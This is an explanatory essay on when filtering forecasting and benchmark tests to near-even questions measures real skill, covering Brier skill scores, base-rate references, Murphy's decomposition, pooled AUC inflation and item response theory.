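# Testing models only on near-even questions: when it measures skill and when it distorts it

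## Base rates, reference forecasts and skill

Filtering a test to near-even questions means keeping only those on which a simple rule of thumb gives no advantage. Forecasting researchers, exam designers and AI benchmark builders all do some version of this, because a test-taker can otherwise score well just by knowing which answers are common. Whether the filter helps depends on what "near-even" means, and people use the term in at least four ways.

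The base rate of an answer is how often it occurs in a stated class of questions, or items. If 90 of 100 yes/no questions about future events turn out "no", the base rate of "yes" is 10%. A program that answers "no" every time, without reading the questions, has an accuracy (the share of its answers that are right) of 90%, entirely because the base rate of "no" is 90%.

Real sets of questions are often lopsided like this. On Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events, 73.3% of markets have resolved "No", according to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*. In the textbook case, Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States in March 1884. Of the 2,803 forecasts in the surviving table, 2,708 were right, or 96.6%. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of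 the time (Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*).

Finley had some ability to predict tornadoes. When he forecast one, it came 28% of the time, against a base rate of 1.8%. Yet he ranks lower on accuracy than a rule that never forecasts one.

### Scoring against a reference

A reference forecast is the forecast that someone has to beat to show skill, such as "No tornado, ever". In its general guide to checking forecasts, the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists the usual choices in meteorology: random chance, persistence (no change from the latest observation) and climatology (the long-run base rate).

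Most serious forecasters give probabilities, and the common score for those is the Brier score: the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The Brier skill score then compares a forecaster with the reference:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference forecast's Brier score)

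A skill score above 0 means the forecaster did better than the reference. Here are three forecasters on the 100 items, with the base rate as the reference. The third gives a probability of 40% to 20 items, of which 8 happen, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which 2 happen.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0% | 90% | (10 × 1² + 90 × 0²) / 100 = 0.10 | 1 − 0.10/0.09 = −0.11 |
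| Always 10% (the base rate) | 90% | (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.09 | 0 |
| 40% or 2.5% | 90% | (20 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.025 × 0.975) / 100 = 0.0675 | 1 − 0.0675/0.09 = 0.25 |

All three have the same accuracy, because none of them ever goes above 50%. Only the third can tell one item from another.

The penalty for "always 0%" is deliberate. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not play, and noted that someone with no skill does best under it by giving the base rate rather than naming the commonest outcome. His example was ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A constant 30% scored 0.42 and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. (He added up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double the modern ones. The skill score, 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55, comes out the same either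 way.)

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can't expect to score better by reporting something other than what she believes, and strictly proper if she would expect any other report to score worse. The Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If she believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting p gives an expected score of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is 0.21 at p = 0.7, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.30 at p = 1. Accuracy isn't strictly proper, because any forecast from 51% to 100% counts as "yes" and has the same 70% chance of being right. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure on yes/no questions.

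Because the skill score is a ratio, it can be gamed and is biased in small samples. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although the gain from gaming the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, shows the small-sample bias in a case where two equally good systems each make N numerical forecasts. The expected skill score of one against the other should be 0 but is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred. He prefers the plain difference between the two scores, which doesn't have this bias. The bias matters for filtering because a filter can greatly reduce the number of forecasts in a test.

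Papers use the name "Brier skill score" for different measures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the standard score, with the base rate as the reference. *FutureSim* (2026) uses the name for 1 minus the sum of squared errors over the outcomes that an AI agent lists. If the agent leaves out the true answer, that answer counts as a 0% forecast. This formula has no reference forecast, and abstaining scores 0.

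### Which reference

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models only the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the later half of the questions, a constant base-rate forecast scored about 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is a skill score of roughly 0.13. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast. These are old models without web search, so the results don't show what current models can do. But a reader needs the base-rate score to tell that 0.234 is bad and 0.183 is modestly good.

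A market price is a much harder reference to beat. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, in which events given a p% chance happened about p% of the time. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that a forecaster can improve on the Brier score of a well-calibrated market by only about 0.01 to 0.03. Suppose that on a set of items the base rate scores 0.216, the market 0.12 and a model 0.11. The model's skill is then 0.49 against the base rate and 0.08 against the market.

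The artist Sterling Crispin's bot, which only buys "No" on Polymarket, illustrates this difference. Nearly three-quarters of markets resolve to "No", so it is usually the right answer, but it is usually a bad purchase because the price tends to include the base rate already. Crispin acknowledged that the bot has to buy below about 73 cents on the dollar to profit in the long run, and Protos reports that it has been losing money.

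### Four meanings of "near-even"

When someone calls a question contested or near-even, they may mean any of these:

a) "Yes" and "no" are equally common in the set that the item comes from.

b) The best cheap forecast for this particular item is about 50%.

c) About half of test-takers pass the item.

d) Human judges split on the answer.

Something is "cheap" if a forecaster can get it without the ability the test is supposed to measure, for example by looking up a base rate or copying a public price. Each of the four invented items below meets one condition and fails the other three.

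| Item | "Yes" answers in its set | Cheap forecast of "yes" | Pass rate | Judges who agree with the recorded answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will tomorrow be dry in this Saharan town? | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Will the home side win this cup final? | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Does grapefruit juice raise blood levels of simvastatin? | 10% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Is this comment rude? | 5% | 5% | 95% | 56% |

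The Saharan item comes from a set in which half the questions ask whether a desert town will be dry tomorrow and half ask whether it will rain there, so the set is balanced but every item is easy.

One question in a test asks about a cup final between two teams with level records, so a forecast from past results gives each team a 50% chance. The test-takers are local reporters who know that the visitors' goalkeeper is injured, and most of them pick the winner. Nobody disputes the result. The other questions are about long shots, so the answer to them is rarely "yes".

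Suppose a pharmacy exam asks whether each of a long list of foods affects the cholesterol drug simvastatin, and the answer is no for nine foods in ten. Pharmacologists agree that grapefruit juice does affect it, and half the students know this. A guess from the base rate would put a 90% probability on the wrong answer for grapefruit juice.

The comment is sarcastic but contains no insulting words, so a word filter gives it a 5% chance of being rude. Nine judges vote five to four for "not rude", which becomes the recorded answer. Nearly every model labels the comment "not rude" and is marked correct. The doubt here is whether the recorded answer should count as correct, which is close to the problem of mislabelled items.

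Strictly, a near-even item is a two-outcome item, such as the cup final, to which a stated reference forecast gives about 50%. The reference must be stated because whether an item is near-even depends on it. If the reference were the betting odds on the morning of the match, those odds would already reflect the goalkeeper's injury, and the cup final would no longer be near-even.

A pass rate, by contrast, depends on both the item and the group of people answering it. If practising pharmacists answered the grapefruit question, the pass rate would no longer be 50%. A 50% pass rate on a yes/no item is also what you'd expect if everybody guessed, so by itself it can't show that the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

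Balancing the set is the easiest of these filters to apply, but it guarantees the least. It stops a constant answer from scoring above 50%, but anyone who notices the word "dry" or "rain" in the Saharan questions still gets nearly all of them right. Paleka and colleagues found a less obvious version of this problem in yes/no questions that other researchers had generated from news articles. They balanced the data so that a constant answer would score 50%, then trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the questions without giving it any articles. The model was older than the events but still got over 80% of the answers right.

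The likely reason is the wording of the questions. One question was whether a recall of apple juice would expand to several brands and 133,500 cases. Nobody would think of that number before the event, so such a specific detail suggests that the answer is "yes". A cue like this is a shortcut, meaning that a model can use it to predict the recorded answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. The same kind of classifier scored only 55% and 59% on questions that people had written in advance for the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

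### Uncertainty that knowledge can remove

Even if a filter finds items with a simple forecast of 50%, a problem remains, because an item can receive that forecast in two very different ways.

A simple forecast can be uncertain for two reasons. It may leave out something knowable, like a goalkeeper's injury, in which case more knowledge would remove that uncertainty. The rest is irreducible, because nobody could have worked out the answer from the information available at the time. Wheatcroft uses football to explain why some irreducible uncertainty nearly always remains. With perfect observations of the world and a perfect model of how it works, you could in theory predict the exact result of a match, but nobody has perfect observations, so the best possible forecast is still a probability.

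The Brier score splits neatly along this line. Let q be the probability that a forecaster would give if she knew everything available and used it perfectly, and let p be the probability that she actually gives. Then, as Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, derives in a slightly different form:

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can eliminate the second term, which is her error, but she can't change the first. The first term is 0.09 when q is 10% or 90% and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when q is 50%.

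Two tests can share a reference forecast of 50% on every item, and so a reference score of 0.25, yet differ in how much a forecaster can improve on it. If the first test consists of fair coin tosses, q is 0.5 throughout and there is no additional information to have, so even the best forecaster expects 0.25, the same as the reference. Suppose the second consists of matches in which an informed forecaster gives one side a 95% chance, favouring each side equally often. She expects 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, for a skill score of 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81. Her improvement of 0.2025 is the squared difference between her forecast and the reference, (0.95 − 0.5)². *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives the general result that, under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who has additional information and uses it optimally gets a better expected score.

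These two tests look the same because about half the items in each resolve "yes", and a market that priced every item at 50% would be perfectly calibrated on both.

When the two are mixed in equal parts, the best attainable skill score is about 0.41, although the formula allows scores up to 1. A model that scored 0.38 on the mixture would look mediocre despite being close to the best possible. Similarly, in Hoessly's simulations with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who knew them all exactly still had a median Brier score of 0.167, or a skill score of about a third against the base rate. Wheatcroft prefers to measure progress towards the score of a perfect probabilistic forecaster rather than towards zero error, but he concedes that nobody knows that score in practice.

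This difficulty mostly disappears for exam questions. Grapefruit juice either affects simvastatin or it doesn't, so q is 0 or 1, and if the answer key is right, knowledge can remove all of the uncertainty. A filter that works well for exam questions could therefore fail on questions about the future.

Filtering also changes what a raw score means. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores on different sets of items confound the forecaster's skill with the items' predictability, and filtering creates a different set. A forecaster who always gives the base rate would score 0.09 on the original 100 questions and 0.25 on a balanced subset, without having become any worse.

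A score on a test filtered to near-even items may or may not reflect skill, depending on which filter is used and which of the four meanings it is applied to.

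## How mixed base rates produce apparent skill

The best argument for filtering is that a mixed test can show skill where there is none. If the questions have different base rates and the scorer uses the overall base rate as the reference, a forecaster who knows only each question's own base rate will look skilled.

Meteorologists noticed this because some of their scores were implausibly good. Thomas Hamill, for example, had published a score for five-day wind forecasts that was much better than experience would suggest. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) showed how such a score can arise without any forecasting ability.

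### Two islands

Hamill and Juras imagine an ocean planet with two small islands, where forecasters can know the local climate but can't predict the weather on a given day. Each island's daily maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is α on island 1 and −α on island 2. The event to forecast is a maximum temperature above zero. For each forecast, they take 100 more random draws from the same island's distribution and use the share above zero as the forecast probability. These draws are independent of the day's actual temperature, so the skill score should be zero.

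With α = 1, the temperature is above zero on 84.1% of days on island 1 and 15.9% of days on island 2. A hundred draws give a forecast close to those figures, so we can treat the forecast as exactly the local base rate. Its expected Brier score is 0.841 × 0.159 = 0.1337 on either island. Across both islands, the temperature is above zero on half of all days, so forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% scores 0.25. The skill score is 1 − 0.1337/0.25, or about 0.47.

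The Claude models in the last section's Polymarket test had a skill score of about 0.13 against the overall base rate. The islanders' score is more than three times as high, and it comes only from knowing where they live.

The pooled set has as many "yes" days as "no" days, but the 50% reference is still wrong for every day in it because it matches only the average base rate.

### Ranking measures

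Many papers report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, instead of a Brier score. (ROC stands for "relative operating characteristic" in meteorology.) The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Mixed base rates can inflate the AUC too, even though it doesn't involve a reference forecast.

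If we pick one day above zero and one day below zero, the warm day comes from island 1 with probability 0.841, and the cold day comes from island 2 with the same probability. Both happen 71% of the time, and the forecaster then ranks the two days correctly. In 27% of cases both days are from the same island, so their forecasts tie. In the other 2.5% the forecaster gets the order wrong. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.707 + 0.267/2 = 0.841, the same as the higher base rate.

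The table gives the expected scores as the two climates move apart, again with the local base rate as the forecast.

| α | Event frequency, islands 1 and 2 | Brier score | Brier skill score against the pooled rate | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 69%, 31% | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 84%, 16% | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 98%, 2% | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

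The forecasts are no better in the last row than in the first. The inflated scores also hide real differences in skill. At α = 2, a forecaster who knows only the climate has a skill score of 0.91 and a perfect forecaster has 1, so knowing more about the weather can add at most 0.09. Hamill and Juras make the same point about comparing models, where a good model and a mediocre one get nearly the same score if the climates are far apart.

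Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the ranking problem as a formula. Among all pairs of one event and one non-event, let λ be the share in which both come from the same group (here, the same island). Then

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUC between groups

A forecaster who knows only each group's base rate gives every item in a group the same forecast, so the AUC within groups is exactly 0.5. But λ, the weight of within-group comparisons in the pooled AUC, is 0.27 with two islands and shrinks quickly as the number of groups grows. If every group contains a single item, λ is zero and the pooled AUC measures only ranking between groups.

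This problem arises in AI research, where several teams have built monitors that watch an AI agent at work and predict whether its attempt will fail, often with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tries two programming tasks ten times each, and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the attempt and uses only the task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over all twenty attempts but 0.50 within each task. In the real data, more than 99.93% of the comparisons between a failed and a successful attempt were across different combinations of model and task, and a predictor of this kind reached an AUC of 0.945. Monitors that looked at the early part of the attempt reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks.

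Bulut found the same thing in attempts to predict, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model will solve a mathematics problem. His reconstruction of a published predictor, which uses only the first four tokens (word fragments) of the answer, had an AUC of 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems.

The pooled number shows that some tasks are predictably harder than others, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues find that this knowledge is useful for deciding where to use computing power. But it's nearly useless for the monitors' intended purpose, which is deciding whether to stop an attempt that is already running. They estimate that stopping early is worthwhile only once the AUC within tasks reaches about 0.84 to 0.93.

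Medical researchers make the same mistake with people in place of islands. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, reviewed studies that predict mood or stress from phones and other sensors. About 77% of the studies compared the algorithm with a single guess for the whole population, although people differ a lot from each other and not much from day to day. DeMasi and colleagues then trained their own models on phone location data. Their best model of whether a student was stressed on a given day was wrong 29.1% of the time, compared with 29.2% for always guessing that student's usual state. All six of their models easily beat the population guess, but none had a statistically significant advantage over guessing each person's usual state.

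### Where the credit goes in a Brier score

Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). To calculate them, group the forecasts by the probability given. Group k contains n_k of the N forecasts, all with probability P_k, and the event happened in a share o_k of them. The overall base rate is ō. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

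reliability = Σ (n_k/N) × (P_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k/N) × (o_k − ō)²

uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)

Reliability is the penalty for probabilities that don't match how often the event happens, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the credit for sorting items into groups with different outcome rates. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a constant forecast has zero resolution, because it puts everything into one group. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall base rate, and Zhu and Ebert stress that it does not depend on the quality of the forecasts. The skill score against the overall base rate is (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty.

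On the two islands, reliability is 0, since the event happens on 84.1% of the days with a forecast of 84.1%. Uncertainty is 0.25, and resolution is (0.841 − 0.5)² = 0.116. Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives the skill score of 0.47. All of the skill is therefore resolution, which comes entirely from the difference between the two climates.

Telling one island from the other counts as much toward resolution as telling one day from the next, so high resolution doesn't necessarily show what the forecaster really knows. Yet people tend to trust resolution. Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can always repair reliability afterwards (if events given 70% happen 60% of the time, it changes 70% to 60%) but can't add resolution.

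Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that resolution is the reference forecast's score minus the score that the forecasts would get after such a correction. Murphy's reference is the overall base rate, but the algebra allows others, and Siegert thinks the base rate is often a poor choice. He tries this on forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a relative of the Brier score for numerical forecasts. Measured against the average climate, the resolution is 0.079 degrees. But summers were getting warmer, and a simple forecast based on the previous summer captures part of that trend. Measured against this forecast, the resolution falls to 0.043 degrees, so nearly half of the weather model's apparent information was already available from the previous summer's temperature.

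For questions about world affairs, the overall base rate also depends on the wording. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, observe that the base rate of "yes" or of "answer A" means little when the questions range from stock prices to disease counts, and that it changes if the organisers label the answers differently. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 questions resolve "yes", and the forecaster who gives 10% to all of them has a Brier score of 0.09 and a skill score of 0. If the organisers reverse half of the questions, including five of the ten that resolve "yes", so that "Will the minister resign?" becomes "Will the minister stay?", she gives the reversed questions 90%. Her Brier score is still 0.09, but the overall base rate is now 50%, and forecasting it for every question would score 0.25. Her skill score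 therefore rises to 0.64, although she knows no more than before.

### Is the pooled score wrong?

In slides about their paper, Hamill and Juras argue that you can calculate skill against a pooled climate but shouldn't, because that reference leaves out an obvious predictor, the island. They are answering the objection that the scores are correct because pooling merely redefines the climate, and the forecasts really do have skill relative to the redefined one. They also cite the statistician William Cochran, who wrote in 1954 that adding up tables of results is legitimate only if the underlying probability is the same in all of them.

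For the islands this seems decisive, since everybody knows which island they are on. I expect less agreement about a question like "Will this ceasefire last until June?"

A forecaster who is asked about a ceasefire has to estimate the base rate, and choosing a sensible class of past ceasefires for this takes judgment. Whether that judgment is part of the skill being tested depends on the purpose of the test. Anyone who filters out questions using such base rates has decided to treat that judgment as separate from the skill.

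Filtering would leave nothing on the two islands, because the local base rate is never near 50%. Hamill and Juras suggest asking instead whether each day will be warmer than the island's own median. Every day then becomes a near-even item, no data are discarded, and the random forecasts score zero, as they should. The drawback is that this doesn't answer a researcher's question about frost. They also suggest scoring each climate separately and averaging the results, which is the idea behind the adjusted scores in a later section. A one-off political event has no median to use as a threshold, so forecasting researchers who want near-even items usually have to select them, for example by looking for questions on which a crowd is unsure.

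### How much of the Polymarket result is base rates?

Li and colleagues compared the models with the overall base rate, so the same doubt applies to the Claude models' lead over it. The larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, had no clear lead. It scored 0.210 on the later half of the questions, statistically indistinguishable from the constant forecast's 0.216.

The reported values of Murphy's three terms for Claude Opus on these questions are 0.012 for reliability, 0.034 for resolution and 0.215 for uncertainty. A forecaster could reach a resolution of 0.034 without knowing anything about particular events. Suppose half of the questions were of kinds that resolve "yes" 13% of the time, and the other half of kinds that do so 50% of the time. The overall base rate would be 31.5%, with an uncertainty of 0.216, and a forecaster who knew only the percentage for each kind would have a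 resolution of 0.185² = 0.034.

That case is invented, and the real models may well have had more skill. But the questions cover sport, weather, crypto, politics and several other fields, and Li and colleagues use one constant for all of them, so their results can't rule it out. The scores by category also lack a baseline for each field, so they don't show where a model is most skilled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sport. If 15% of the weather questions resolved "yes", a constant forecast of 15% would also have scored about 0.13 on weather. If 40% did, a constant 40% would have scored 0.24, and the model's skill would be considerable.

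The average correlation between the Claude models' squared errors on the same question was 0.53 for older events and 0.75 for events after the main cutoff date. Li and colleagues think the models were all hedging towards similar base rates. The correlation is only weak evidence of hedging, since good forecasters also tend to be surprised by the same events.

The design may also understate the models' skill. They had no web search, which would probably have improved their scores. Li and colleagues also didn't compare them with market prices or expert forecasters, so it's unclear how much better than 0.19 anyone could have done.

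### What the average already discounts

All this favours near-even items. But if the score is an average Brier score, those items already count for most of it.

Always predicting the base rate b gives an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), so a forecaster can improve on it by at most 0.25 per question when b is 50% and 0.0475 when b is 5%. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a set of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate of the coin flips. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster has the better average score, about 0.10 compared with 0.125. The table also includes a forecaster who knows only the two base rates, and gives skill scores against two references.

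| Forecaster | Coin-flips | Rare events | Average Brier score | Skill against each question's own base rate | Skill against the overall base rate (27.5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Better on coin-flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The gain on coin-flips is larger than it may look, because a calibrated forecaster needs to give about 82% or 18% on every one of them to score 0.15. Still, the other forecaster is doing something almost impossible, and in many fields that ability would be the more valuable of the two. Paleka and colleagues give an earthquake stronger than magnitude 9.3 as one example of a rare event.

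They also say that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, this is true for events rarer than about 1%. Telling 40% from 60% improves the score by 0.1² = 0.01 per question, and perfect foresight of a 1% event improves it by 0.0099. It isn't true for 5% events, where perfect foresight improves the score by almost five times as much as telling 40% from 60% does.

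Using the right base rate for each question doesn't remove this imbalance. The slides by Hamill and Juras give an example of two places that both get a 5% forecast of heavy rain and stay dry. The first has a base rate of 5%, so the forecast has no skill there. The second has a base rate of 25%, so the skill score there is 1 − 0.05²/0.25² = 0.96. The two scores average 0.48, but adding up the squared errors before dividing gives 0.923, because the second place accounts for 96% of the reference forecast's total squared error.

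Real rain forecasts show a similar effect. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of U.S. forecasts of whether more than 5 mm would fall. They used the equitable threat score, which should be 0 for random yes/no forecasts and is 1 for perfect ones. Scores were higher where such rain was more common. A single table for the whole country gave a score of 0.415, but when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often it rains that much and averaged the groups' scores, they got about 0.28.

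On Paleka and colleagues' hundred questions, forecasting the overall base rate for every question scores 0.199, while forecasting each group's own base rate scores 0.149. The difference of 0.05 is credit for knowing which questions are near-even and which are long shots. Keeping only the near-even questions removes that credit, but so does a skill score measured against each group's own base rate, which doesn't require dropping any questions.

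The filter also removes the rare events, which made up only 16% of the remaining 0.149. Coin-flips already made up the other 84%, so the gap between the two forecasters grows but their order stays the same. The skill score of the forecaster who is better on coin-flips rises from 0.34 to 0.40, while the score of the one who foresees every rare event falls from 0.16 to 0.

The filter changes the AUC much more, because every pair counts equally and 63% of the pairs in this set compare a coin-flip with a rare event. Someone who knows only the two base rates has an AUC of 0.78 on all hundred questions and 0.50 on the coin-flips alone.

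## Which items tell test-takers apart

Exam designers also like near-even items, but they mean items that about half of test-takers pass, whatever the answer is. This preference comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for human exams and AI researchers now apply to benchmarks.

The theory gives each test-taker a single number for ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, on the same scale. The scale has no natural units, so analysts often set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker passes an item is

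P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Plotted against ability, P forms an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% where ability equals difficulty. The remaining number, a, is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. If an item has difficulty 0 and a = 1, a test-taker one unit below average passes it 27% of the time, and one unit above average 73%. If a = 3, the figures are 5% and 95%, so a single answer is usually enough to tell the two apart. If a = 0, everybody passes half the time, as with a question about a fair coin toss.

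Statisticians call this the two-parameter curve because each item has an a and a b. They estimate a, b and each test-taker's ability from a table of who passed which items.

### What one answer is worth

Suppose two test-takers differ slightly in ability. One answer to an item helps to tell them apart if the curve is steep, because their chances of passing then differ more. It helps less if the answers are noisy. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single answer, coded 1 or 0, is P(1 − P). Fisher information combines the two:

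information = slope² / variance = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

This peaks at P = 50%. Answers are noisiest there, but the curve is also steepest there, and the slope counts squared.

With a = 1, an item gives 0.25 units of information about a test-taker who has a 50% chance of passing it, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. One item at 50% therefore gives as much information as about 2.8 items at 90% or 25 at 99%. Hard items that a test-taker has a 10% or 1% chance of passing give the same information as those at 90% and 99%, respectively.

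Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a hundred items that a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the standard error is 0.2. If the chance is 99%, the standard error rises to 1, which is as large as the spread of ability in the whole population.

An item's information is also proportional to the square of its discrimination, a. An item with a = 2 that a test-taker has a 90% chance of passing provides 0.36 units of information, while an item with a = 1 and a 50% chance provides 0.25. A designer who selects items by pass rate alone could therefore discard the more informative item.

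The expression P(1 − P) also appeared earlier, as the expected Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate. There, P is the probability of the event, while here it is the probability that a test-taker gets the item right. Both expressions are the variance of a yes/no result and peak at 50%, which makes the two kinds of near-even item easy to confuse.

The Saharan question from the first section comes from a balanced set, but nearly everyone passes it, so it is worth very little here.

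### Guessing

On a multiple-choice item, someone who knows nothing still passes some of the time. The three-parameter curve therefore adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With blind guessing, c is 25% for four options and 50% for two. Dividing the squared slope by the variance again gives

information = a² × (P − c)² × (1 − P) / [(1 − c)² × P]

An item is most informative when 2P² − P − c = 0, which gives a pass rate of (1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4. That is 50% without guessing, 68% with four answer options and 81% with two. The table shows the information from one item with a = 1.

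| Chance of passing | No guessing | Four options | Two options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.145 | 0.027 |
| 68% | 0.218 | 0.155 | 0.061 |
| 81% | 0.154 | 0.131 | 0.090 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.071 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A two-option item with a 50% pass rate gives no information about ability, because test-takers who pass it half the time are guessing, and so are those who are less able. A two-option item with a 60% pass rate gives less than half as much information as one with a 90% pass rate. The best two-option item gives about as much information as an open-ended item that 90% of people pass.

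Confusing a 50% outcome rate with a 50% pass rate can produce a test that fails to tell test-takers apart. Suppose a designer writes yes/no items, makes half of the answers "yes", and keeps the items that about half of test-takers pass. Blind guessers also pass about half the items on a balanced test, so the designer may have kept the items on which everybody guesses. The designer should have looked for pass rates near 81%.

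The floor can differ from one divided by the number of options. In the pharmacy exam from the first section, students who know nothing about grapefruit juice will answer "no", since that is right for nine in ten foods on the list. They all get this item wrong, so the floor is close to zero and a 50% pass rate means that half the students know the answer. If half the foods on the list affected the drug, the guessers would split evenly, and the same pass rate would mean that nobody knew. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) first set the floor at 1/2 or 1/4, then estimate it separately for each item, since it can fall below chance when a wrong option attracts many models.

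In the classroom polls analyzed in *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026), "false" was the correct answer to 54.6% of the two-option questions, which is close to even. But the average difficulty of the whole collection was −1.59, so most students found most questions easy. Students also tended to choose "true", so a guesser would be more likely to be right on true statements than on false ones, even though the format is the same.

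### No fixed set suits every model

P is the chance that a particular test-taker passes the item. An item with a = 1 and b = 0 gives 0.25 units of information about a model of ability 0. A model of ability 2 passes it 88% of the time, so the item gives 0.105 units about that model, and at ability 4 it gives 0.018. If a benchmark builder keeps only the items that today's average model passes half the time, the test will measure average models well and the best ones badly.

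An item with higher discrimination (a) is informative over a narrower range of ability. When a test-taker's ability matches the item's difficulty, an item with a = 2 provides 1.0 unit of information, four times as much as an item with a = 1. When ability is two units above or below the difficulty, it provides only 0.07, less than the 0.105 from the item with a = 1.

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the answers of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. When they picked the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination, the strong models all got the same score, because those items only separated strong models from weak ones.

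Picking 1,000 items by Fisher information worked much better. Among the strong models, the resulting ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.90 with a ranking based on human preferences, compared with 0.24 for the full set of items. (Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.) However, these figures fit a comparison of only seven models, in which case 0.90 means that one of the 21 pairs is in the wrong order. The item parameters also came from the same models that were then ranked.

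Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, reanalysed 29,309 of these items and calculated what share gave almost no information (below 0.0001) at different levels of ability. The share was 44% for a model of median ability and 88% for the strongest model. It was lowest, at 21%, a quarter of the way up the ability range.

Whether high scores make a benchmark obsolete depends on which models it has to compare. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) consider a benchmark obsolete when most models score above 90%, but not when only the best two or three score around 95%, because it still separates the rest. For a lab that wants to compare its newest model with a rival's, however, the second kind of benchmark is also obsolete if both models are among those top scorers.

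### Choosing the items as the test goes on

Computerized adaptive testing gives each test-taker different items. The program starts with an estimate of the test-taker's ability, usually the average, and presents the item that provides the most information at that level. It raises the estimate after a correct answer and lowers it after a wrong one, so the next item tends to be harder or easier accordingly. The test ends after a set number of items or once the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

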